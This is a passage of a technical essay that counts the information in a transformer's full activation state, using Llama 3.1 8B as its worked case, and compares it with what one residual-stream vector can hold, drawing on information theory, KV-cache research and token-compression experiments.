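# Counting the state of a transformer against the width of its residual stream

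## What is being compared, and what a complete self-representation would be

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Given a text, such a model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Along the way it produces many intermediate numbers, which researchers call activations. It keeps its running results in fixed-length vectors (ordered lists of numbers), one for each piece of the text, and every part of the network takes its input from these vectors. Each vector holds a few thousand numbers, while the activations for a long text total billions or more.

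This disproportion gives a quick argument that a language model could not hold a complete representation of its own processing, because the residual stream is much narrower than the state it would have to represent. The conclusion may be right, but the argument only compares counts of numbers. It doesn't establish how much information each side carries or what a complete representation would require.

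### One token through the network

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of |V| entries. The context length, n, is the number of tokens the model is processing. Most current language models are "decoder-only", meaning the computation at each position uses only that position and earlier ones. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives equations for each step.

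A transformer keeps a vector of d numbers at each position and updates it at each layer. This vector is called the residual stream, and its length d is the width of the model. Its first value at position i is the embedding of the token there, which the model looks up in a table with one row of d numbers for each vocabulary entry.

The vector then passes through L layers with the same design but different weights, the numbers set during training. Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), with a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each.

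Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block contains H heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the stream vector by three weight matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors, usually of d/H numbers each: a query, a key and a value. For position i, the head takes the dot product of the query there with the key at every position j up to and including i. It divides the results by √(d/H) and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1:

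aᵢⱼ = softmax over j ≤ i of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √(d/H))

These weights are the attention pattern. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the products, and uses one more matrix to map the sum back to d numbers. The model adds the outputs of all H heads to the stream at position i. In "The keys that the guard lost were", for example, a head at "were" might put most of its weight on "keys" and copy over the information that the subject is plural.

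The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the d numbers of the stream by a matrix to get m numbers, applies a nonlinear function to them, multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to d numbers, and adds these to the stream. The m values in the middle are the neurons. Ferrando and colleagues mention a helpful way to picture them: each neuron acts as a detector for some pattern in the stream, and the strength of its response decides how much of a particular vector the MLP adds. One whole layer therefore comes down to two additions:

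x′ = x + attention(x and the stream at earlier positions)
x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into |V| scores, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the same steps for the new position. It reuses the keys and values of earlier positions, which it has stored in the KV cache.

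All the activations together, at every layer and every position, make up the full state: residual vectors, MLP activations, queries, keys, values and attention patterns. Llama 3.1 8B, an openly released model from Meta, serves well as a concrete case, since *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives its dimensions:

- d, the width of the residual stream: 4,096
- L, the number of layers: 32
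- H, the number of attention heads in a layer: 32, in groups of four that share one set of keys and values
- m, the number of neurons in one MLP: 14,336
- |V|, the size of the vocabulary: about 128,000
- n, the context length: anything up to 128K tokens (131,072)
- b, the number of bits in which the hardware stores one number: usually 16 when developers run models of this kind

### The residual stream as a communication channel

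The comparison between what a transformer computes and what its residual stream can hold goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a founding text of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what networks compute. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the stream does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added. They described it as a communication channel because layers have no other way to pass results to one another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents the stream this way.

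The dimensions of the residual stream serve as its bandwidth. Different layers can use different subspaces, or sets of directions within the d-dimensional space, and what one layer adds stays until another cancels it. Elhage and colleagues expected space to be scarce because a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 25 × 4 = 100 to one. The later layers contain just as many neurons, and only one vector per position connects the two groups. In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP is 3.5 times as wide as the stream, so the ratio halfway through the model is 16 × 3.5 = 56.

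These ratios follow from the network's design. The observations by Elhage and colleagues were more tentative. Some neurons had output weights pointing almost opposite to their input weights, so they would tend to erase what they detected, and some attention heads seemed to do the same. Elhage and colleagues called these "hints" of a kind of memory management, which one would expect if space in the stream were scarce.

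The 100-to-1 ratio comes from a discussion of how layers communicate and why a vector that carries so many messages at once is hard for a researcher to interpret. That discussion did not address self-knowledge, and the ratio can't be applied to it directly. The ratio describes a single position, while the full state covers the whole context. It also counts neurons as if each could vary freely, but the 14,336 neurons in one MLP of Llama 3.1 8B are a fixed function of the 4,096 numbers that the MLP receives, so they contain no more information than those numbers do.

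### Bits, entropy and the pigeonhole principle

The bit measures information separately from how many numbers are used to represent it. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) defines it using a switch with two stable positions, which stores one bit. N switches have 2ᴺ possible settings, so they store N bits. Identifying one of M possible states takes log₂ M bits, rounded up if the code must use whole bits.

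Suppose a panel has three lamps, each either on or off, so it has eight possible states. A two-bit register has only four settings. Any rule for recording the panel's state in the register must give at least two states the same setting, and someone who sees only that setting cannot know which of those states the panel is in. This is the pigeonhole principle: if there are more items than boxes, some box holds at least two items.

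If the panel is rewired so that the third lamp lights exactly when the first two differ, the three lamps can show only four states. The register can record the first two lamps, and anyone who knows the wiring can work out the third. The raw count is still three, but the information content is two bits. A transformer's activations are constrained far more tightly, because the weights and tokens together determine all of them, apart from small rounding differences between runs. We can therefore infer very little from the raw count alone about how many bits the transformer's full state contains.

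Some states are also likelier than others, and Shannon's entropy takes this into account. For states with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ M, when all M outcomes are equally likely. If the panel's eight states have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64 for each of the other four, the entropy is exactly 2 bits. A code that gives short labels to common states and long labels to rare ones will then use two bits on average. The register, however, always has two bits. If it reserves a setting for each of the four most likely states and lets the other four share those settings, a reader who always guesses the more likely state will be right 15 times out of 16. Whether two bits are enough therefore depends on whether rare errors are acceptable.

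For long messages this difference matters less. Shannon proved that among long sequences of a given length, only about 2^H have any real chance of occurring, where H is the total entropy in bits, and that the rest have a negligible combined probability. He estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50% redundant, even counting only statistical structure within about eight letters, so plausible texts are a tiny fraction of all possible strings. He also proved that when a device transforms messages by a fixed rule, its output cannot have more entropy than its input. A transformer with known weights computes its activations this way, so they cannot have more entropy than its input.

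### Four standards of self-representation

Whether a model could represent itself completely depends on what counts as a complete representation. Comparing sizes rules out a literal copy. The comparison is relevant to an identifying code only when both sizes are measured in bits. It is a weaker objection when the model can look things up, and it is barely relevant to a summary.

The strictest requirement is a literal copy, which has a matching number for each number in the full state. The three lamps would need three bits even after the rewiring, because a literal copy includes every lamp, however they are wired. A single residual-stream vector is too small to be such a copy. It has d numbers, but by the last layer the stream at that one position has taken L + 1 successive values of d numbers each, counting the embedding and the result of every layer. A larger representation would also fail,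 because the copy is inside the model and so is part of the full state. It would have to contain a copy of itself, and so on without end.

Probably no one needs a self-representation this complete. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) ask what self-description a system would need in order to improve itself indefinitely. Even for this demanding purpose, they do not require a literal, uncompressed copy of every weight. Their model is John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton, a machine with a tape that describes it. The machine avoids the regress by using the tape twice. It follows the tape as instructions to build a new machine, then copies the tape as it would any other data. Computer programs that print their own source code work on a similar principle. For a language model, the equivalent description would cover its weights and the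 code that runs them. A model could have a good description of these without having one of its activations during a particular text, or the reverse.

An identifying code only has to take a different value for every full state that could occur; it need not match the state number by number. Someone who knew the weights and had unlimited time could then recover every part of the state from it. This is the most useful sense of "complete self-representation", and the one to which the pigeonhole principle applies. The two-bit register is an identifying code for the rewired panel but not for the original one. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to self-models in general: if two physical states share one encoding, a self-model that has access only to the encoding cannot distinguish them. The paper concludes from this that every self-model is an incomplete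 projection of a richer reality. The first step is sound, but the conclusion also requires the encoding to be coarser than the set of states that can occur. This is plausible for a physical system with continuous dynamics, but for a digital network with known weights, whose states follow from a finite string of tokens, one has to check it by counting.

The lookup standard requires that the model be able to fetch any part of its full state when it needs that part, so the information need not all be recorded in one place. Transformers can already do some of this through attention, but *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a restriction. A layer can read the cached representations of every earlier position, but it cannot read anything the model computed there at the layer's own depth or deeper. Lookup requires less of any single vector than an identifying code does, but a model could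 meet either standard without meeting the other. A vector might identify the full state in a form that no layer can decode, or the model might be able to fetch every part even though no vector in it identifies the whole.

The loosest standard is a summary good enough for report and control: the model represents some facts about its own state and can state them correctly and act on them. For the lamps, one bit would be enough to record whether most of them are on. Studies of introspection in language models generally work at this level. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), for example, analyses single directions in the residual stream, each of which has a single number as its activation. The difficulty of meeting this standard has little to do with the size of the summary and comes from how the report must be caused. *Emergent Introspective Awareness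 in Large Language Models* (2026) requires, among other things, that the description be accurate, that the model not infer its state merely from reading its own output, and that it register the state internally before or while it reports it. If a model calls itself a transformer because it was trained to use the phrase, it describes itself accurately without inspecting its own workings. A few bits could satisfy these criteria if they had the right causal history. Even a perfect identifying code would fail if nothing in the network could turn it into a report.

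## Counting the full state, first in numbers and then in bits

The raw count is the size of a literal copy of the full state, and the information content is the length of the shortest code that identifies it. With its context full, Llama 3.1 8B has a raw count of about 8.9 trillion numbers, or 142 trillion bits at 16 bits each. About 2.2 million bits are enough to identify the same state. The literal copy is about 64 million times larger because most activations can be computed from other activations, and all of them can be computed from the tokens.

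### The raw count, term by term

The residual stream takes L + 1 successive values at each position, each consisting of d numbers, so n positions contribute n(L + 1)d numbers. The m neurons in each of the L layers add another nLm.

Each of the H heads has a query of d/H numbers, so the queries total nLd numbers. Llama has fewer keys and values because its heads share them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 8 key-value heads per layer. With G key-value heads per layer, the keys and values together total 2nLG(d/H) numbers.

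The number of attention weights grows quadratically with the length of the text. At position i, a head assigns one weight to each of the i positions it can see, including its own. Over all n positions, one head produces 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 weights, so the model's LH heads produce LHn(n + 1)/2. The table gives each term for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Activations | Formula | Per position | 1,000 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
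|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual vectors | n(L + 1)d | 135,168 | 135 million | 17.7 billion |
| MLP activations | nLm | 458,752 | 459 million | 60.1 billion |
| Queries | nLd | 131,072 | 131 million | 17.2 billion |
| Keys and values | 2nLG(d/H) | 65,536 | 66 million | 8.6 billion |
| Attention patterns | LHn(n + 1)/2 | 1,024 × i at position i | 513 million | 8,796 billion |
| Total | | | 1.30 billion | 8,900 billion |

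Residual vectors and MLP activations total 593,920 numbers per position, or 145 times the width of the stream. The residual vectors account for 33 widths and the MLP activations for 32 × 3.5 = 112. Queries, keys and values bring the total to 193 widths. These counts grow in proportion to the length of the text, while the attention patterns grow with its square. At 1,159 tokens, the attention patterns contain as many numbers as the residual vectors and MLP activations combined, and at full context they contain about 113 times as many.

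A machine running the model never holds the full state in memory at once. *WUSH-KV* (2026) explains that only the keys and values have to persist, because the model uses each query once and discards it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the KV cache takes 128 KB per token, or about 17 GB at full context. The full state would take about 17.8 TB, a thousand times as much, because it includes everything the model has computed, whether or not it is still stored.

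### Activations that follow from the residual stream

Attention patterns make up almost 99% of the raw count at full context, and every one of them is redundant. A head computes its pattern from queries and keys, and it computes those from the residual vectors. Elhage and colleagues collapse the two steps into one equation, in which x stands for the residual vectors and W_Q and W_K for the matrices that produce queries and keys:

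A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

Software written this way would be extremely inefficient, but the resulting pattern is the same. Llama also normalises the stream before the head reads it, and rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The equation omits both operations, but neither brings in outside information, so anyone who has the residual vectors and the model's weights can recompute all 8.8 trillion attention weights.

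Without the attention patterns, 104 billion numbers remain. Queries, keys and values are also functions of the residual vectors, and removing them leaves 78 billion. The MLP activations can be removed too. An MLP reads the stream after its layer's attention block has added to it, but that sum can be computed from the residual vectors at the start of the layer. This leaves only the residual vectors, which contain 17.7 billion numbers.

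Engineers use this redundancy to save memory when they train large models. Training needs the activations twice, first to compute the output and then to work out how each weight should change, and storing all of them in between takes a lot of memory. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to store activations only at the boundaries between layers and recompute everything inside a layer when the second pass reaches it. This added 30–40% to the execution time in the paper's training runs.

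The same trade is possible when a finished model runs, where the KV cache often takes up the most memory. *XQuant* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) stores the normalised input of each layer instead of its keys and values, then recomputes them when needed by multiplying that input by the key and value matrices. In models whose heads don't share keys and values, this halves the memory, because one vector of d numbers replaces two. *XQuant* also rounds the stored numbers to a few bits each, which makes its results approximate, but without the rounding the recomputed keys and values would be exact.

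In six small open models (135 million to 4 billion parameters), keys and values recomputed from the vector entering each layer match the cached ones bit for bit at every layer with ordinary attention. All six models also generate the same 30 tokens with or without the cache, though 1.7 to 3.8 times more slowly without it. The only mismatch is in Google's Gemma 3 4B, where each position in 29 of the 34 layers attends only to a window of recent positions. In those layers the values match but the keys do not, because the recomputation numbers positions from the start of the text and the cache numbers them relative to the window. A program could correct for this by tracking the offset, so the mismatch does not show that the keys contain extra information.

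### One stored vector in place of every layer's keys and values

One could go further than these results and claim that one residual vector per token can replace the entire KV cache. On Gemma 3 4B, this would cut the memory per token from 136 KB (34 layers × 4 key-value heads × 256 numbers × 2 for keys and values × 2 bytes) to 5 KB (2,560 numbers × 2 bytes).

The exact reconstruction does not support that comparison, because it used the vector entering each layer and so needed 34 vectors per token. Together these take up 170 KB, more than the cache they would replace. Tomar and colleagues had the same problem with Llama 3.1 8B, where each layer adds 2,048 numbers per token to the cache (1,024 for the key heads and 1,024 for the value heads), while the layer's input has 4,096. Storing the input would therefore take twice as much memory. Instead, they split the key and value matrices into factors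 ahead of time and store a smaller projection of the input, which is the same size as the cache but easier to round.

Storing one vector per token is enough for every layer only if the software runs the layers again. If it stores the embeddings, it can compute the first layer's keys and values directly, but the twentieth layer's keys depend on what the first nineteen layers added to the stream. To get them, the software has to repeat those nineteen layers, with attention over all the earlier positions. This is a valid way to trade time for memory. It also makes storing the 5 KB embedding unnecessary, because the software can look it up from the token's number in the vocabulary, which fits in three bytes.

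Vectors kept from the middle of the network have a different limitation. The software can compute every later layer from them, but not the earlier ones. An experiment on a 135-million-parameter model demonstrates the forward computation by replacing the residual stream for a question about France, at some layer, with the stream for "What is the capital of Australia?" The model then answers "Canberra" with exactly the probabilities it gives for the Australian question, whichever layer the replacement happens at. This follows from the network's design, since the replacement leaves no information from the question about France for later layers to use. The experiment shows that the vectors at one depth, taken at all positions, determine everything deeper, but it gives no way to recover the shallower layers by multiplication.

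Software can also exploit some redundancy between layers without rerunning them. Each layer adds a fairly small change to the stream, so the inputs of successive layers are similar. Tomar and colleagues plot these inputs for Llama 3.1 8B and find them far more similar than successive layers' keys or values. A variant of their method stores only the differences between layers. On Llama 2 7B, at 3 bits per number, it uses a tenth of the memory of the ordinary cache, and perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each next token, rises by only 0.01. This compression is approximate and relies on the statistics of the vectors, whereas rerunning the layers removes the same redundancy completely.

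### The limit that the tokens set

If the software may rerun the layers, every residual value after the embeddings is also redundant, which reduces the 17.7 billion numbers to 4,096 × 131,072, or about 537 million. Each token determines its embedding, so the state reduces further to a list of 131,072 tokens.

The limit on information content is a matter of counting. For fixed weights and deterministic arithmetic, a text t produces one full state, S = f(t). Two different states cannot come from the same text, so there are at most as many states as texts. A text of n tokens has |V| possibilities at each position and |V|ⁿ in total. Identifying one full state therefore takes at most

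log₂(|V|ⁿ) = n log₂|V| bits

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* rounds the vocabulary to 128,000 entries. The Hugging Face configuration file for a model with the same dimensions lists 128,256 entries and a maximum context of 131,072 tokens. With these figures, each token takes 16.97 bits, and a full context takes 2.22 million bits, or about 278 KB. Including texts shorter than the full context increases the number of possible texts by less than one part in 100,000, which adds a negligible fraction of a bit.

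If all texts are possible, the full state also cannot contain less than n log₂|V| bits. It includes the embedding at every position, so an observer can match each embedding to its token and recover the text, unless two tokens have identical rows in the embedding table. The size of the set of possible states is therefore exactly n log₂|V| bits, and no code that identifies the state for every text can be shorter. For comparison, one residual vector has a nominal capacity of 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits.

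### Why more layers add no information

Adding layers does not increase the number of possible full states. With a vocabulary of four tokens and texts of three tokens, there are 64 possible texts, so a given model has 64 possible full states, and 6 bits identify any one of them. A model with two hundred layers produces a hundred times as many layer results for each text as a model with two layers, but it still has only 64 possible full states.

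Entropy gives the same result when some texts are more probable than others. Let X₀ be the embeddings at all positions and X₁, X₂ and so on the residual vectors after each layer. The entropy of all of them together is the entropy of the first, plus whatever uncertainty each later set adds once the earlier ones are known:

H(X₀, X₁, …, X_L) = H(X₀) + H(X₁ | X₀) + H(X₂ | X₀, X₁) + …

Each layer computes its result from the one before by a fixed rule, so every term after the first is zero. The total is therefore H(X₀), whatever the value of L, and its limit does not depend on the width or the number of neurons. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, but it has the same vocabulary and 128K context as the 8B model, so its limit is also 2.22 million bits. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) confirms the context length.

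The later layers are still useful because they put information into forms that later computation can use. For example, a text determines whether its subject is plural before any layer runs, but the embeddings do not mark the plural subject in a way that a later layer can use to choose a verb.

Although many of a transformer's operations can map different inputs to the same output, its layers almost never lose the distinction between different texts. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts produce different hidden states with probability one, if the initial weights are random and training consists of ordinary gradient descent. The proof uses the smoothness of the network's operations as functions of its weights. For any two texts, either every setting of the weights produces the same hidden state for both,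 or only a set of measure zero does. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing a setting that gives the two texts different hidden states, then show that training steps do not move the weights into the measure-zero set.

They also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text from the residual vectors of a single layer. It works from left to right. At each position, it tries the tokens of the vocabulary one at a time, computes the vector each would produce at that layer given the tokens already recovered, and keeps the token whose vector matches. At worst it tries the whole vocabulary at every position, so the number of trials grows in proportion to n, whereas a search over whole texts would face |V|ⁿ candidates. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same inverse problem using a search guided by gradients. It likewise treats the text as contained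 in the vectors and the difficulty as computing it efficiently.

The theorem applies to real-valued activations with unlimited precision. Nikolaou and colleagues note that quantisation, which rounds numbers to a coarse grid, can create collisions. A whole layer of a model running at 16 bits has plenty of room, because the vector at each position has 65,536 bits and a token needs only 17. The guarantee is weaker where few bits have to distinguish many texts. The exact limit for the full state does not depend on this theorem, because the state includes the embeddings.

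### Likely texts take fewer bits

The figure of 17 bits per token applies if every string is equally likely, including long runs of random fragments. Real text needs far fewer bits, as Shannon's estimate of the redundancy of English already implied. The model's perplexity gives a more precise figure, because it equals 2 raised to the average number of bits per token that a code based on the model's predictions would use. Tomar and colleagues measured the perplexity of the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B as 6.24 (about 2.6 bits per token) on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and 9.54 (about 3.3 bits per token) on C4, a collection of web pages.

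At the same number of bits per token, a full context of such text would take roughly 350,000 to 430,000 bits, less than a fifth of the maximum. This kind of code gives unlikely texts labels longer than 17 bits per token, so its average is a poor guide to the worst case. The decoder also needs the weights, because it has to run the model to compute which continuations are probable.

The number of bits also depends on how the text was produced. If the software always picks the most probable token, the prompt determines the continuation, which adds no bits. A prompt of 1,000 tokens followed by 10,000 tokens generated this way contains at most 17,000 bits of information, even though the raw count covers all 11,000 positions. If the software instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, each token picked adds information. If the picks come from a pseudorandom generator with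 a known algorithm, the prompt and the generator's seed determine everything that follows.

### Counting the same numbers twice

Several common shortcuts inflate the raw count, such as counting a separate set of keys and values for each query head. In Llama 3.1 8B, four query heads read each key-value head, and *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes that this fan-out is not an additional dimension of the cache. The model computes 8 sets of keys and values per layer, so counting 32 gives 262,144 numbers per position, four times too many.

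Each generated token adds one position to the state. The activations at earlier positions do not change, because each position attends only to itself and the positions before it. Adding up the full state after each of 1,000 generated tokens is therefore another error, since it counts the first position's activations 1,000 times.

In other cases there is no single correct answer, and the count has to follow a stated convention. Korthikanti and colleagues needed to know how much memory training takes, and derived a formula that engineers still find useful. For a text of s tokens, a batch of b texts, a width of h and a attention heads, one layer takes up

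sbh(34 + 5as/h) bytes

The figure of 34 bytes is for an older design, in which the MLP is four times as wide as the stream and the heads do not share keys and values. Two of the bytes store dropout masks, which exist only during training and record which activations are switched off at random. The other 32 bytes hold 16 numbers for each unit of width. The convention in the table above gives 8 numbers for the same design: 1 for the residual vector, 4 for the neurons and 3 for queries, keys and values.

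The difference arises because Korthikanti and colleagues count everything that training has to keep. They include each neuron's value before and after the nonlinear function, the stream before and after normalisation, its value between the attention block and the MLP, and the combined output of the heads before the last matrix of the attention block. These are all real activations, but most differ from another item on the list by one fixed operation. A similar choice arises with Llama, whose MLP computes two lists of 14,336 numbers and multiplies them together. Counting both lists and their product triples the MLP term. Korthikanti and colleagues also include all s² pairs in their attention term, even the half that the restriction to earlier positions sets to zero.

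Including the scores for the next token would add another 128,256 numbers per position, about 31 times the width of the residual stream. The raw count can therefore differ by a factor of two or three depending on how the state is defined, so arguments that rely on such a factor are weak. The information content is the same under all these conventions, because each extra number is a function of the tokens.

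### Experts that do not run

Many recent models replace the MLP with a mixture of experts. Each layer then contains many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The rest do no computation at that position, so they have weights but no activations.

DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model, has 61 layers, a width of 7,168, and 2,048 neurons in each expert, according to *LIMINAL* (2025). Each mixture-of-experts layer has 257 experts. One always runs and the router selects eight more for each token, so the layer produces 9 × 2,048 = 18,432 MLP activations per position. Counting all the experts would give 526,336, nearly 29 times too many. The router selects experts using the residual vector, so the identity of the active experts adds no information either.

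Each attention layer of DeepSeek-V3 compresses its input into 512 numbers that all 128 heads share, plus 64 for position, and derives each head's keys and values from these. Whether to count the compressed vector, the expanded keys and values, or both is again a matter of convention. For storage, the compressed vector is the relevant one, because nothing else has to persist.

### Who knows the weights

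The limit of n log₂|V| bits assumes that whoever decodes the state already has the weights. Without them, the tokens do not determine any activations. A self-contained description would also have to include the weights, which take up to 128 billion bits for a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each. That is more than 57,000 times the information in a full context of tokens.

It is still about 1,100 times less than the raw list of activations at full context. For short texts, listing the activations takes less space than listing the weights. At 1,000 tokens, the activations come to 1.30 billion numbers, or 21 billion bits. But the weights are the same for every text, so a description of many states needs them only once. While a particular model is running, its weights do not vary, so they contribute nothing to the entropy of its state.

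If the question about self-representation is which of its possible states a model is in, it is natural to treat the weights as known, because the model computes with them at every step. A description for a reader who lacks the weights has to include them, which makes it far larger. A claim about "the whole model" can confuse identifying the model's state with describing the model in full, weights included.

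### Differences between runs

The derivation also assumed deterministic arithmetic, and in practice the same text can produce slightly different activations on two occasions. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. In the 16-bit format that Llama uses, the representable numbers just above 256 are 258 and 260. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding 1 again changes nothing. Adding the two 1s first gives 258. (Real hardware usually keeps more digits while it adds, which makes the discrepancies smaller but does not remove them.)

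The order of addition varies mostly because of other traffic on the server. Providers group requests from many users into batches, and the programs that run on the graphics processor split up their sums differently depending on the size of the input (*LLM-42*, 2026). *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) traces one case through actual code, where the batch size determines how many pieces an attention computation is split into and which part of the text each piece sums over, so the bits of the result change even when the request is identical. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis that attributes most of the variation to changes in server load. It rejects an older explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, because the operations that would cause such a race hardly occur when a language model runs.

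The exact bits can also depend on the hardware. Repeating a computation on a single device typically gives the same bits, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). Two generations of graphics processor can still give different bits, because their software may divide the sums in different ways and the chips handle the intermediate digits differently.

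All this requires only a small correction to the limit. The full state is now determined by the tokens and how the machine carried out each pass through the network. If a pass can be carried out in c ways, it adds at most log₂ c bits. If c is 1,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, each pass adds up to 10 bits. A prompt may need only a few passes, because the software processes many positions together, but generated text needs one pass per token. In the extreme case of a full context generated token by token, the correction adds about 1.3 million bits to the original 2.2 million. The raw count is still some 40 million times larger.

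The correction can be ignored if the code only has to reproduce activations up to rounding error, but a code that must reproduce every activation to the last bit has to record the order of the sums or rely on software that fixes it. *LLM-42* describes how small rounding errors can build up from layer to layer and eventually tip the choice between two tokens with nearly equal scores. From that point the two runs process different texts, but the token bits already cover this difference because the chosen token is part of the text.

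## Measuring what one residual vector can hold

One residual vector in Llama 3.1 8B has a nominal capacity of d · b = 65,536 bits, so it can take at most 2^65,536 different values. Whether that is enough to identify the full state depends on the length of the text, because each token adds at most 17 bits while the vector stays the same size.

### The break-even length

The two sides are equal when n log₂|V| = d · b. Solving for n gives the break-even length:

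n = d · b / log₂|V|

For Llama 3.1 8B this is 65,536 / 16.97, or about 3,860 tokens. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula as an upper limit on the number of tokens a model could generate from one vector. For Llama 3.2 1B, which has half the width, the formula gives 1,931 tokens.

Beyond the break-even length, a single vector cannot distinguish every possible context, by the pigeonhole principle. There are 2^67,875 texts of 4,000 tokens, so each of the 2^65,536 vector values would have to represent 2^2,339 texts on average. Neither better training nor more layers can change this. At full context, the state is 2.22 million bits, 34 times the vector's nominal capacity.

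Below the break-even length, the count doesn't rule out a distinct vector for every text, but it also doesn't show that a model produces them. A badly trained model could give two ten-token texts the same vector.

If the software always picks the most probable token, the tokens it generates add no bits and so don't count towards the limit. After a 3,000-token prompt, the state contains at most 51,000 bits however long such a continuation is, and one vector has nominal room for that many even at full context.

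The proof also covers every possible string of tokens, and nearly all of those are gibberish. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia articles and web pages implies 2.6 to 3.3 bits per token, so 65,536 bits would be enough for roughly 20,000 to 25,000 tokens of likely text. This longer limit is a weaker result because it allows failures on rare texts. It also doesn't prove that longer likely texts must collide, since a better predictor than Llama might need fewer bits for them.

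### Storing a text in one input vector

Kuratov and colleagues measured how much of the nominal capacity a model can use. They froze the model's weights and placed one vector of d trainable numbers in front of a text, as if it were the embedding of an extra token. An optimiser adjusted these numbers for up to 5,000 steps to raise the probability the model assigned to each token of the text. Each text had its own vector, which started from random values. The longest runs took 10 to 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

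A text length passed if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly. Kuratov and colleagues used teacher forcing, so the model predicted each token from the vector and the true preceding tokens, even if its earlier predictions were wrong. They used text from Project Gutenberg books, fan fiction published after October 2024 (too late for the models to have trained on it) and random words from a list of 100,000.

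Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens of a book or fan fiction from one vector, and 792 tokens of random words. The model can predict much of a book without the vector but very little of a random list, so these lengths reflect the model's predictions as well as the vector's contents.

To separate the two, Kuratov and colleagues computed the information gain, which is how many fewer bits it takes to encode the text using the model's predictions when the model has the vector. The gain was 4,866 bits for books, 4,769 for fan fiction and 4,541 for random words. These figures differ by only 7%, although the token counts differ by a factor of two. The gain was also about the same when a text was too long to store. The vector therefore seems to supply a roughly fixed number of bits, which cover more tokens when the text is predictable.

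The measured capacity of 4,866 bits is 7.4% of the nominal capacity, or 1.19 bits for each 16-bit number. The share is much higher when counted in tokens, since 1,568 tokens is 41% of the 3,860-token limit. Kuratov and colleagues subtract the tokens that the model would have predicted correctly anyway, which leaves 1,094 tokens, or 28% of the limit. But the limit assumes 17 bits per token, and the gain for books is only about 4.4 bits for each of those 1,094 tokens.

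The table gives the results for books across all 14 models, with the last two columns computed from the others.

| Model | Width | Longest text (tokens) | Information gain (bits) | Bits per dimension | Share of 16-bit capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 80 | 396 | 0.52 | 3.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 96 | 431 | 0.42 | 2.6% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 793 | 0.39 | 2.4% |
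| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 128 | 740 | 0.29 | 1.8% |
| OPT 1.3B | 2,048 | 128 | 713 | 0.35 | 2.2% |
| OLMo 1B | 2,048 | 384 | 1,901 | 0.93 | 5.8% |
| Sheared LLaMA 1.3B | 2,048 | 512 | 1,835 | 0.90 | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 512 | 2,120 | 1.04 | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 1,024 | 3,292 | 1.07 | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 4,866 | 1.19 | 7.4% |
| Mamba 130M | 768 | 32 | 371 | 0.48 | 3.0% |
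| Mamba 370M | 1,024 | 128 | 585 | 0.57 | 3.6% |
| Mamba 790M | 1,536 | 256 | 1,012 | 0.66 | 4.1% |
| Mamba 1.4B | 2,048 | 512 | 1,600 | 0.78 | 4.9% |

Width alone does not determine how many bits a vector can hold. The six models of width 2,048 range from 0.35 to 1.04 bits per dimension, and Kuratov and colleagues suggest that better pretraining explains much of the difference. The number of bits also depends on the text for some models. The Pythia models stored noticeably more bits with random words than with books (1,108 against 793 for the 1.4B model). The same method also works on the Mamba models, which are not transformers.

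The table uses a width of 3,072 for Llama 3.2 3B, as listed in Guha's *Representational Capacity* (2026). Kuratov and colleagues list the width as 4,096 and conclude that the 8B model makes much better use of a vector of the same size. Most of that difference disappears with a width of 3,072, because the 3B model then stores 1.07 bits per dimension instead of 0.80, compared with 1.19 for the 8B model.

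Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 512 tokens from a single vector and 7,168 from sixteen, or 448 per vector. The limit for one vector therefore can't come mainly from an inability to reproduce long texts.

### Perfect reconstruction and better searches

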